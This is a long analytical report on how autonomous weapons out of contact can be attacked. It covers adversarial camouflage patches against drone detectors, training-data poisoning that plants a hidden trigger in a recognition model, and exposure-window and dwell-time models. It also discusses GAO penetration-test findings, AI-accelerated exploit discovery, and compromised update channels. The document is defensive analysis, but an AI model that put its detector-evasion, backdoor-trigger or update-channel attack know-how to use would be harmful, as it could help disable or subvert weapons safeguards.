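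An attacker who wants to avoid the break-in has to put the pattern on the target itself. Defence researchers have explored this as a new kind of camouflage. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), another TNO paper, notes that aircraft and ships are too large to hide easily under nets and proposes patches that mislead the detector directly. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing in military colours to hide people from drones. In digital tests, the pattern defeated the detector used to design it 93 per cent of the time, but it defeated another detector, YOLOv3, only 40 per cent of the time. An enemy who does not know which model a weapon carries should expect a pattern to work less often, though how much less varies greatly from model to model.

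### Tampering with what the model learns

An attacker who can add or relabel training pictures, for instance at a supplier, can also change what the model learns to recognise. Crude poisoning of the training data makes the model less accurate overall, which tests before delivery may reveal.

A hidden trigger is harder to find. An attacker could slip several hundred pictures of tanks with a small yellow triangle into the training set, all labelled as lorries. The model may learn to recognise ordinary tanks correctly but classify any tank with a yellow triangle as a lorry. Tests without triangles would not reveal the problem. Years later, enemy crews could paint yellow triangles on their tanks so that the weapon mistakes them for lorries. Unlike code planted in a weapon's software, the trigger has no separate instructions for an inspector to find, because it is spread across the same millions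 of numbers that the model uses to recognise targets correctly.

Pictures of enemy equipment are often scarce, which may make training data easier to poison. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) assembled more than 71,000 labelled vessels to train a detector for port defence. Only 300 of them were crewless attack boats, taken from 261 public web images and video frames. A few dozen planted pictures would make up a substantial share of a group that small. No public account documents a poisoned weapon, so this risk is inferred from how the models learn.

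Amoroso and colleagues state that neither adversarial inputs nor poisoning can be patched, because both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. Retraining a model on misleading examples makes it more resistant to similar ones, but does not remove the weakness the way a few lines of code remove a faulty length check. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a human operator to remain as a fail-safe. An operator cannot fill that role for a weapon out of contact once the mission has begun.

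### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Patterns that fool target recognition in digital tests often fail to do so in the real world. Printers reproduce them imperfectly, the light changes, and the camera moves and captures less detail the higher it is. Most published physical tests use civilian cars or scale models in place of military vehicles, and their results range from complete success to complete failure.

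*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital and physical results for patches on and around cars. The patches' designers had full knowledge of the detector. In digital tests, strips laid around a car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was there by 86 per cent. In the physical tests, for which the paper cites an earlier study, roof patches worked better than strips. Seen from about 40 metres up, a printed roof patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres lowered the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level, while strips lowered it to between 43 and 75 per cent. Roof patches gave much less consistent results from a drone 60 metres above a car park, where in one case confidence remained at 75 per cent of its normal level.

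A smaller experiment found no effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a pattern using colours measured from their own printer and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed the models from distances equivalent to flying at 21 to 49 metres, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 attempts. The experiment was too small to tell whether the pattern works worse in reality than in simulation, where its success rate was 12.1 per cent. Even if the true rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would occur about one time in twenty (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05).

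Their simulations help explain why impressive pictures of such attacks can mislead. When they computed a pattern for one particular frame, ignoring the limits of printing, software that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel missed 47 per cent of the vehicle beyond the area the pattern covered. With a pattern designed to work on every vehicle and from every height, it missed 6.5 per cent. Against the same software, the printable pattern's success rate fell from 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

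Higher success rates tend to come from tests whose conditions favour the attacker. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 per cent success, but its test used a projector and 18-centimetre scale models in near-darkness, with few images. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage film on a 1:18 model car defeated detectors 66 to 73 per cent of the time, less often than in simulation. The review *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* notes that real flights are also hard to compare with simulations, because aerial test sets record what the detector found but not the viewing geometry.

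The best evidence that a pattern can work in flight comes from consumer drones that follow a person. These drones judge their distance by the size of the box their software draws around the person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used an umbrella printed with a pattern that shrinks this box. The software calculates that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer until it crashes or somebody can catch it with a net gun. The team pulled its own test drone close enough in every trial when it had full knowledge of the tracking model. The attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software the team did not have, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1.

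These drones were following people within 20 metres, much closer than a weapon would normally be when selecting a target. Pulling an explosive drone closer is also a poor defence. The finding that applies to weapons is that the umbrella kept working while the drone moved in response to it, which a test on still photographs cannot show.

### Decoys and disguises

Simple decoys may work as well for an enemy as adversarial patterns. For decades, minesweepers have towed equipment that imitates a ship's magnetic field and noise, so that naval mines explode harmlessly. A cheap transmitter that imitates a radar could draw a Harpy away from the real one. Dummy tanks with heaters that imitate the engine work the same way. An enemy can make these decoys without a copy of the weapon's software, and a decoy can waste the weapon as well as protect the target.

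The laboratory results support this objection. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine tenths of a patch's apparent success against object detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. Woo and Lee found that optimising the pattern helped more, but even a random patch on the roof reduced the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20 per cent, while an optimised patch reduced it to 6 per cent.

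At sea, disguise also looks more useful than patterns. Reifschneider tested digital versions of patches for the hulls of crewless attack boats against a shore camera's detector. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but the detector did not relabel a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 configurations. Houthi forces, however, have used ordinary fishing boats for attacks in the Red Sea, some with dummies as crew. Here the disguised boat is the weapon and it misleads the defender's camera, but the same disguise could protect a military boat from an autonomous weapon that relies on a camera.

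Adversarial patterns still have uses. A patch that works one time in five would be a poor defence for a single headquarters, but it might be worth printing for a thousand lorries. Patterns may also suit objects that are too big to cover or replace with a dummy. It would be more alarming if an enemy could make a weapon attack a school bus or its own side, but there is less physical evidence for this. Most of the experiments above only hid an object from the software, which is easier than making the software mistake it for a particular other object.

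### Comparing one sensor with another

Misleading two different kinds of sensor consistently is harder than misleading one. The simplest cross-check raises an alarm if radar detects an object and the camera does not. This catches a patch that only hides a boat from the camera, because the hull still reflects radar, but it misses a disguise that causes the boat to be misidentified in the camera image, because both sensors still detect the boat.

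Reifschneider therefore checked the camera's classification of each boat against the boat's movement, since fishing boats and yachts rarely head straight for a port installation at high speed. The study took tracks of real, harmless vessels from their own position broadcasts, which stood in for radar, and replaced the last part of each track with a simulated attack. It assumed that the disguise had already fooled the camera. A limit on how fast a boat closed on its target detected 94 to 95 per cent of supposed pleasure boats attacking directly at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A limit on speed alone detected 12 per cent, though it was useful against fast boats that approached at an angle.

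An attacker can stay below both limits, but staying below the limit on closing speed means taking at least 31 minutes to approach from six nautical miles away. The attacker can also behave normally and turn late, which may leave the defender about a minute of warning. Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9 per cent of harmless vessels and 12.3 per cent of pleasure boats.

The check's reliability depends on how independent its sensors are. An earlier defence for self-driving cars used the same camera to identify an object and measure its movement, so an attack on the camera could corrupt both results. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella to defeat this type of check by keeping the false box consistent from one frame to the next. Adding a thermal camera helps against a printed pattern that has no effect on heat, but attackers can design for that sensor too. *AdvDyn* (2026)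 describes a patch that changes how strongly a surface gives off heat, which defeated an infrared detector on 81 per cent of test images.

Designers must also decide what a weapon out of contact should do when its sensors disagree. A port can send a patrol boat to check a flagged vessel or call it by radio, so a false alarm for one pleasure boat in eight may be tolerable. A weapon that attacked every boat it flagged would kill civilians. Designers could program it to hold fire whenever its sensors conflict, which is safer for bystanders but lets an enemy protect a target by making them disagree. If they program it to prioritize one sensor over the others, the enemy needs to mislead only that one.

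## How does time out of contact widen the window for undetected attack?

The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more time an enemy has to attack it and the longer its operators go without a chance to notice. Vignard warned that a long deployment, particularly without communication, gives an adversary more time to discover and exploit vulnerabilities undetected. An enemy can look for flaws without having the weapon at hand but must reach it to exploit them. How long the attack then stays hidden depends on when someone next checks the weapon.

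### Two clocks

The exposure window is the time during which an enemy can exploit a vulnerability before someone removes it or withdraws the weapon. It opens well before launch, when the makers freeze the software, or stop changing it, so that testers can approve a fixed version. Until then, the makers routinely fix newly found flaws. After the freeze, an enemy can use anything it learns about the code, even while the weapon is in storage.

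If the makers of the patrol vehicle described earlier freeze its software 26 weeks before a six-week patrol, its exposure window will have lasted 32 weeks by the time it docks again, with less than a fifth of that spent at sea. If a small drone stays in its box for two years after the freeze and then flies for 20 minutes, almost all of its exposure comes before take-off.

The second clock measures dwell time, the time from a compromise to its detection. A compromise is a state in which an attacker can read, alter or control part of a system. Detection requires somebody to look in the right place and recognise the compromise. The patrol vehicle's operators can check for one each week when it surfaces, or only after six weeks if its reports contain too little information to reveal an intruder. If a supplier's programmer planted the hostile code, dwell time began before the vehicle left the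 dock.

A check can reveal an intruder but leave the flaw open to other attackers. Patching that flaw can close the exposure window without removing the intruder who is already inside.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the quantities depend on each other. They are not estimates for any real weapon.

Let λ be the average number of usable attacks that arrive per week. An attack is usable if the enemy has a working exploit and a way to deliver it to this weapon. If such attacks arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in a short interval Δ*t* is about 1 − λΔ*t*. A period of length *T* contains *T*/Δ*t* of these intervals. Multiplying their chances together gives e^(−λ*T*) as the intervals become very short, so the chance of at least one compromise by time *T* is

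*P*(*T*) = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

| Time during which the enemy can reach the weapon | λ = 0.02 a week | λ = 0.2 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 week | 2% | 18% |
| 6 weeks (the patrol) | 11% | 70% |
| 13 weeks | 23% | 93% |
| 32 weeks (freeze to return) | 47% | over 99% |

At the lower rate, the risk from the patrol alone is 11 per cent. If the enemy could reach the vehicle as easily in the factory and the dock as on patrol, the risk since the freeze would be 47 per cent.

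For dwell time, suppose that someone checks the weapon every τ days and that each check catches a compromise with probability *p*. A compromise happens, on average, halfway between two checks, so the next check is τ/2 days away. The average number of checks needed to catch it is 1/*p*. The first comes after τ/2 days and each further one takes another τ days, so the mean dwell time is

τ/2 + τ(1/*p* − 1) = τ(1/*p* − 1/2)

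With a perfect check every seven days, the mean dwell time is three and a half days. If the check catches only half of all compromises, the mean rises to ten and a half days. If it catches one in ten, the mean is 66.5 days, longer than the patrol. From there, doubling the share of compromises caught cuts the mean to 31.5 days, while doubling the frequency of checks cuts it to about 33. Weekly contact is therefore of little use if the weekly report lacks the information needed to detect a compromise.

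The two clocks together make long missions worse than the table suggests. If nobody can check the vehicle at sea, it spends an average of *T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ compromised during a patrol, which is close to λ*T*²/2 when λ*T* is small. At 0.02 attacks a week, that is about 2.4 days for a six-week patrol and 9.3 days for a twelve-week one. The compromised time almost quadruples because doubling the length of the mission nearly doubles the chance of a compromise and also gives each intruder longer to work unseen.

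### Does isolation also keep the attacker out?

The weakest assumption in this model is that λ stays the same when a weapon loses contact, because whatever cuts off the operators may also cut off the enemy. The patrol vehicle surfaces for ten minutes a week, or about one hour in six weeks. If an attack can reach it only by radio, and attacks arrive at random, the table's one-hour row applies, and the risk falls from 11 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

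That result depends on attacks arriving at random moments. An enemy who knows when the vehicle surfaces can prepare an attack and wait. The risk then depends on the number of contacts and hardly at all on their length. If each surfacing carries a 2 per cent risk, six carry a risk of 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11 per cent, and isolation has not reduced the navy's risk. Surfacing at irregular times would help, as would a receiver that accepts only authenticated messages.

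The risk also depends on why the weapon is out of contact. Seawater blocks the enemy's radio signals as well as the operators'. Radio silence and jamming, as described earlier, can leave the weapon's receivers open to enemy signals. With jamming, λ may even rise, because the enemy already has a transmitter within range when the weapon loses contact with its operators.

Radio isolation does not keep out people with physical access to the weapon. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes tests that distinguished remote users from insiders, who have authorised access, and "near-siders", who have only physical access, such as visitors touring a warship. One weapon kept out remote users satisfactorily but not the other two groups. Isolating such a weapon at sea would remove a threat that its designers had already dealt with, but would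 not protect it from people who could tamper with it at the dock or in the factory.

Isolation may therefore reduce the chance of a compromise enormously or not at all. It is much clearer that isolation lengthens dwell time, the period a compromise goes undetected, because operators who cannot exchange messages with a weapon cannot inspect it.

The model also treats each weapon separately. If a whole fleet shares one flaw, a 23 per cent risk may mean a 23 per cent chance of losing every weapon at once, rather than the loss of about a quarter of them.

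### How US testers got in without anyone noticing

GAO reviewed security tests that the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons that were mostly still in development. GAO withheld the weapons' names. Nearly all the major programmes tested had vulnerabilities that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers could look up on the internet.

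Once inside, teams could often move through the rest of the system. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system and see how the operators reacted. Another displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

The findings on detection matter more for weapons out of contact, because the systems involved had people at their controls. Even so, one team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went undiscovered despite being deliberately "noisy", making no effort to hide.

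GAO's examples show several ways a check can fail, each of which lowers *p* in the dwell-time formula. Some intrusion detection systems, which look for suspicious activity, correctly flagged the testers, but the users never learned of it. One of these systems was always "red", so its operators had stopped paying attention. Several weapons logged the testers' activity, but the operators did not read the logs, and one weapon had no written procedure for reading them. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

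Noticing the attack was not always enough either. Some operators tried to block a team, but it easily got around their measures. Others needed outside help to restore their system, and a weapon at sea would not have that help.

These results concern crewed and supervised American weapons, and they are now eight to fourteen years old. GAO warned that programmes could fix flaws before a weapon entered service, and that its examples did not apply to every system. Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, saying that a real attacker does not face the testers' limits on time and money. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure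 of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying.

A three-week test cannot record an intrusion that goes unnoticed for a year. The dwell time of "several weeks" in that case is therefore a minimum, and it occurred while the operators were in full contact with their system.

The more recent *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, rates 6 of 12 weapons and other military systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Survivability also covers physical threats, but cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason for the poor ratings. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be real, but with only 12 systems, a result at least this high would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the underlying rate had stayed at 30 per cent.

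In the same report, DOT&E says that US Navy ships reported more of the testers' staged intrusions when they had an embedded cyber defence team and responses prepared in advance, and it attributes the increase to that support. Skilled people on the spot can evidently raise *p*, but an uncrewed weapon has none on board, and a remote team can help only while there is a link. Attackers could also gain physical access. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E's assessment programme ran nine missions to test the physical security of military sites, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that would have let an intruder go on to attack the computers.

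### When surprising behaviour is normal

Without a technical check, operators may have to judge a weapon by its behaviour, using a brief report or what they can see from a distance. Learning systems make this harder because they sometimes surprise people even when working properly. Vignard gives the example of a move that experts called "non-human", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A spectator could not have told from the move alone whether the program was playing brilliantly or malfunctioning.

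A surprise is stronger evidence of a compromise when healthy weapons rarely produce one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one weapon in a hundred is compromised, and that a compromised weapon does something surprising on half its missions. If a healthy weapon does so on 2 per cent of missions, a surprise raises the chance of a compromise from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, which would justify an investigation. If a healthy weapon does so on 25 per cent of missions, the chance rises only to about 2 per cent. About 98 in every hundred investigations would then find a healthy weapon, and operators would soon start ignoring surprises.

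A careful attacker would also avoid causing unexpected behavior. Stuxnet passed the normal signals through most of the time, and a weapon under similar control could behave normally until it reached a particular place or date.

### How long flaws used to stay secret

How fast usable attacks arrive depends partly on how long an enemy can keep a flaw secret. Until recently, the best data on this came from the American research organisation RAND. Its 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon, analysed 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group that RAND called BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers.

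The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53. The analysis used a method from medical statistics to account for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. Writing an exploit took far less time than the flaw's remaining life, with more than 70 per cent of exploits finished in 31 days or less.

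RAND also measured how often outsiders found and published flaws that the group was holding. The typical figure was 5.7 per cent over a year and 0.87 per cent over 90 days. If an enemy knew a secret flaw in the vehicle at launch, the chance that an outsider would expose it during a 13-week patrol was therefore less than 1 per cent. Permanent contact would not have helped much with patching, because the makers would have had no patch to send. On these figures, the main disadvantage of isolation was that nobody could see the intruder.

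Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how the US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it finds, adds that the sample was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas a military would most like to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The exploits were also mostly for widely used products, including 55 for Microsoft's and 39 for Linux. Far fewer people can examine code written specially for a weapon, so flaws there might stay secret longer, but no public data can confirm this.

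Other measurements give shorter lifespans. Vignard cites an estimate that flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and fixes them, although the Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computers for almost two and a half years. A later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, examined 233 flaws recorded between 2014 and 2022. Those in companies' IT infrastructure lasted 1,115 days on average, and those in home routers and similar devices lasted 1,078. The team rarely knew when a flaw had first entered the code, so it counted from the last major update before the discovery. If a flaw was older than that update, its actual lifespan was longer.

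Tierney and colleagues, who were helping the Marine Corps budget for its own cyber weapons, estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. An exploit stops working when the target updates its software, so the attacker must keep developing new ones. Mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. A weapon with frozen software receives no updates until it returns, so an exploit against it does not expire during the mission, and the attacker can wait for an opportunity without paying for a replacement.

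Frozen software also keeps flaws that newer versions no longer have. Programmers sometimes remove a flaw without noticing when they rewrite code for other reasons. Ablon advises attackers to consider such flaws because older versions still contain them, and advises defenders to search the older versions that remain in heavy use. Ablon also advises defenders to use physical isolation, which supports the view that isolation can lower λ if they also keep track of removable media.

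### What AI has changed

RAND's figures describe a time, now past, when people found flaws by hand or with fairly simple tools. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about a month later the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

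Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates computers use to prove their identity to each other. The maintainers have since patched the flaw, but devices with an older copy of the library still have it.

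None of this evidence comes from tests on weapons, although GAO notes that many weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities. An enemy can search those components for vulnerabilities without capturing a weapon, but it would still need a stolen copy or a captured unit to search the parts found only in the weapon.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found, from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws, that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Kovacs's news report on that analysis, *Google* (2026), flaws found by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs instructions on a machine from a distance. For a weapon that still has a receiver switched on, such a flaw is more dangerous than one that requires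 physical access.

A tenfold rise in discovery need not raise λ tenfold, because defenders use the same tools and an enemy cannot use flaws they remove before the freeze. The date of the freeze therefore matters more now. A weapon whose makers searched its code with a 2026 model before freezing it may be safer than any earlier weapon, but one frozen in 2024 faces attackers with tools its makers did not have. If those tools raised λ from 0.02 to 0.2 a week, the risk over six weeks in the worked example would rise from 11 to 70 per cent.

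AI has also shortened the time between the first news of a flaw and a working exploit. Software companies normally publish the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If a patch is released on the day a vehicle leaves for six weeks without installing it, the vehicle would return just before the details are published. On a 13-week patrol, it would spend about half the mission with an unpatched flaw whose details are public.

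Even that grace period is disappearing, because a patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. An attacker may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a navy could help an enemy just by revealing that it had recalled its vehicles to repair their chart software.

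The worked example can include such a moment by letting the rate change during the mission. If λ is 0.02 a week for the first two weeks and rises to 0.2 when the makers release a patch, the chance of a compromise by the end of the six weeks is

1 − e^(−(0.02 × 2 + 0.2 × 4)) = 1 − e^(−0.84) ≈ 57%

This assumes that the enemy can reach the vehicle throughout. A patch makes connected users safer once they install it, but its release puts the vehicle in more danger, because the enemy can study the patch and the vehicle cannot install it.

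Patching has also fallen behind discovery. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, although many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The historical rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year is probably too low for software that many people now search with similar models, since they are likely to find the same flaws. Faster rediscovery would shorten the life of an enemy's secret exploits, but it helps only weapons that the resulting patches can reach.

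### Proving what software is running

Remote attestation lets a device prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. It can shorten dwell time because operators do not have to trust the device's own report that all is well, which an intruder could fake.

It relies on a small protected chip that holds a secret key. When the device starts, each program is measured before it runs. To measure a program means to calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. The chip combines each new fingerprint with its existing record:

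*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old) ‖ *H*(program))

Here *H* is the hash function, *R* is the record and ‖ means placing one value after the other. Software can add to the record but cannot overwrite it, so a hostile program that starts later cannot erase the evidence of how it got there. The operators then send the device a random number they have never used before. The chip signs this number and the record together. The operators check the signature and compare the record with the one approved software would produce.

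The procedure needs contact because of the random number, which prevents an intruder from saving a signed answer from when the software was intact and sending it again later. A challenge and its answer take up only a few hundred bytes, so the patrol vehicle could easily exchange them during its ten minutes on the surface. A weapon under radio silence could receive the challenge but would have to transmit to answer it. If designers replaced the random number with the time from a protected clock, the weapon would not need to receive anything, but it would still have to transmit.

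With attestation at every surfacing, the interval between checks in the dwell-time formula is seven days. The probability of detection, *p*, is high if the intruder replaced a program file, but low if the intruder got in through a malformed chart file and changed only the computer's memory after the start-up measurements. An intruder who knows the schedule might also restart the vehicle with its original software just before it surfaces.

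Attestation identifies the version of the software, so it does not detect an unknown flaw in the approved version. It also misses a recognition model poisoned during training, because the model's fingerprint matches the one the operators approved. A weapon whose satellite receiver is following false signals passes too, since its software has not changed.

A weapon can use the same measurements while it is out of contact. Its chip can withhold the key to an encrypted set of target profiles unless the record matches the approved one. This check needs no outside message and protects the profiles if an intruder has replaced the start-up software, but it also misses the attacks that remote attestation misses. The operators would not learn that the key had been withheld until the weapon next made contact.

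## Can a deployed weapon be patched, or repair itself?

Operators can patch a deployed weapon if they can get a tested fix to it and its computer can install the fix without help. They often have to bring the weapon back first. Self-repair is less developed. A weapon's computer can restart a failed program or reload a clean copy of it, but software that removes an intruder without human help has mostly been limited to designs, simulations and small trials.

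### Writing and testing the fix

The patch for the patrol vehicle's chart software is only a few lines long. Before the navy can send it, the makers must check that the corrected program still reads every valid chart and that nothing else on the vehicle relies on the old behaviour.

On real weapons this can take longer than the vehicle's six-week patrol. Officials from one American programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complex. A weapon's components depend on each other, so changing one can disrupt another. A bad patch could be catastrophic on an aircraft or missile, rather than just inconvenient as it is on an email system. Installation after testing takes more time, and some deployed systems must return to specific locations to be patched. GAO accepted that there are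 valid reasons to delay or forgo patches, but pointed out that some weapons therefore operate with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

Repairs can be delayed for reasons other than isolation. One team of testers found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. Officials had a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. Most of these weapons were still in development, so engineers presumably had ready access to them.

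These findings date from 2018. AI now helps programmers find flaws and write fixes much faster, but it does less to shorten tests that must run on the weapon's own hardware. If flaws are found faster than a programme can test the fixes, its officials have to leave more flaws unpatched or test each fix less thoroughly.

Testing updates less is also risky. In July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. An uncrewed vehicle that failed this way at sea would have no technician aboard to repair it.

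### Sending it and installing it

Once the makers have tested the patch, they sign it by calculating its hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and using a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The vehicle carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If anyone changes even a single byte of the patch before it reaches the vehicle, the check fails.

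Transmission time depends on file size and link speed. The table uses round figures for both.

| What the navy sends | By sound underwater, 1 kilobit a second | By satellite, 100 kilobits a second | By cable at the dock, 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the changed bytes (20 kilobytes) | 3 minutes | 2 seconds | Under a second |
| The whole chart program (10 megabytes) | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 1 second |
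| A new recognition model (2 gigabytes) | 185 days | 44 hours | 3 minutes |

The vehicle surfaces for ten minutes a week, which is too short to receive the whole chart program, so it would have to store the first part and collect the rest a week later. Sending only the changed bytes avoids this, but the makers must then know which version is on board, because the changes work only on that version. This method rarely helps with a recognition model, because retraining alters most of the numbers in it. Sending a new model at ten minutes a week would take more than five years.

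One-way contact causes a different problem. If the vehicle can receive but must not transmit, it cannot ask for the pieces it missed. Suppose the navy divides the patch into *N* blocks, the link loses a fraction *r* of them at random, and the navy sends every block *k* times. The chance that the vehicle ends up with the complete patch is

(1 − *r*ᵏ)ᴺ

If a file has 10,000 blocks and each transmission loses a tenth of them, the vehicle has a 37 per cent chance of receiving the whole file after four transmissions, 90 per cent after five and 99 per cent after six. With a two-way link, the vehicle could list the missing blocks, and the navy would have to send only about 11 per cent more than the original file. Better coding can bring the amount sent over a one-way link close to this, but the navy still gets no confirmation, so it has to plan as if the vehicle might be running either version.

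The vehicle checks the patch's signature and version number before installing it. It also checks its own condition, because a computer should not restart in the middle of a manoeuvre. A careful design keeps two copies of the software. The vehicle runs copy A while it writes the patched version to copy B, so a power failure halfway through leaves A intact. It then restarts from B. If B fails a self-test several times in a row, a small start-up program switches back to A.

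This fallback prevents the kind of crash loop that CrowdStrike's customers suffered, but it does not catch a patch that runs smoothly and reads every depth on the chart as a metre too deep. Companies with connected products usually update a few units first and watch them before updating the rest. Nobody can watch a submerged vehicle, so its engineers have to write the self-test before they know what might go wrong. If the vehicle goes back to A, it is vulnerable again, and the navy won't find out for at least a week.

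### The update channel as a way in

The update channel exists to replace a weapon's software, so an attacker who controls it may not need any other flaw. The attacker can also use the channel to send the same malicious code to many weapons without finding or approaching any of them.

Attackers broke into an update channel of this kind in July 2025. A Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front distributes "1001", altered firmware (the software built into a device) for Chinese DJI quadcopters. It removes limits on height and distance, lets the drones ignore no-fly zones and fly without GPS, and turns off the identification signal that some drone detectors rely on. The group doesn't publish the firmware. Technicians at designated service centres install it from special laptops, which receive new versions from the group's servers.

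Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that attackers got into the servers, put a false message on the laptops' screens and shut the servers down. The group behind the firmware told hundreds of service centres to stop using the laptops. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* gives the same account, but both rest on the group's own statements. These are fairly good evidence that the attack happened, since the group had little to gain by admitting it, but weaker evidence that the attackers left the firmware alone. The group first called the risk of hidden code "extremely low", then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes, but an intruder who had been in the servers for longer could have altered an earlier version.

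The group says technicians had modified 200,000 drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, a rate Shakirov calculates at about 560 a day. Some experts consider such figures impossible to verify. If they are roughly right, the stoppage delayed several hundred drones a day, although Russian units had other ways to modify them. Drones that already had the firmware did not need the servers to fly. If the attackers had secretly replaced the firmware instead, they could have compromised hundreds of drones each day until someone noticed the change. Most drones of this type have a human pilot, but an autonomous weapon that gets its software from a workshop laptop would be exposed in the same way.

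Nobody claimed responsibility, but Shakirov considers Ukrainian intelligence a reasonable guess. In February 2024, Ukrainian intelligence and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine had both claimed an attack on COS Project, another Russian group that alters drone software. Users could not update their drone controllers during that attack, apparently because a flood of traffic had overwhelmed the servers. Kyiv Post, reporting Ukrainian military intelligence's claim about what appears to be the same operation, wrote that Russian forces lost access to their drones. That account comes from one side in the war, and a server failure would not normally stop a drone that already has its software.

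### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A valid signature shows which key signed an update, but not that the update is harmless, so signatures offer protection only if attackers cannot get their own code signed. Stuxnet carried genuine signatures from two companies. In 2020, attackers added hidden code to a product of the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and about 18,000 customers received the signed update.

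The Update Framework, a public design for distributing software, divides signing authority among several keys because it assumes that attackers will sometimes steal one. One set of keys signs the list of approved files, with the hash and length of each. Another signs a record of which versions of the lists belong together, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones. A third signs a short-lived file identifying the latest record, so that an attacker cannot hide a new patch indefinitely behind an old list. The owners of the root keys keep them offline and use them to sign the list of other valid keys and to replace those keys after a theft.

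The owners can also require several signatures for the same decision. Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each of three keys, and the thefts are independent. If any one key is enough to approve an update, the attacker succeeds about 14 per cent of the time. If the vehicle demands two of the three, this falls to

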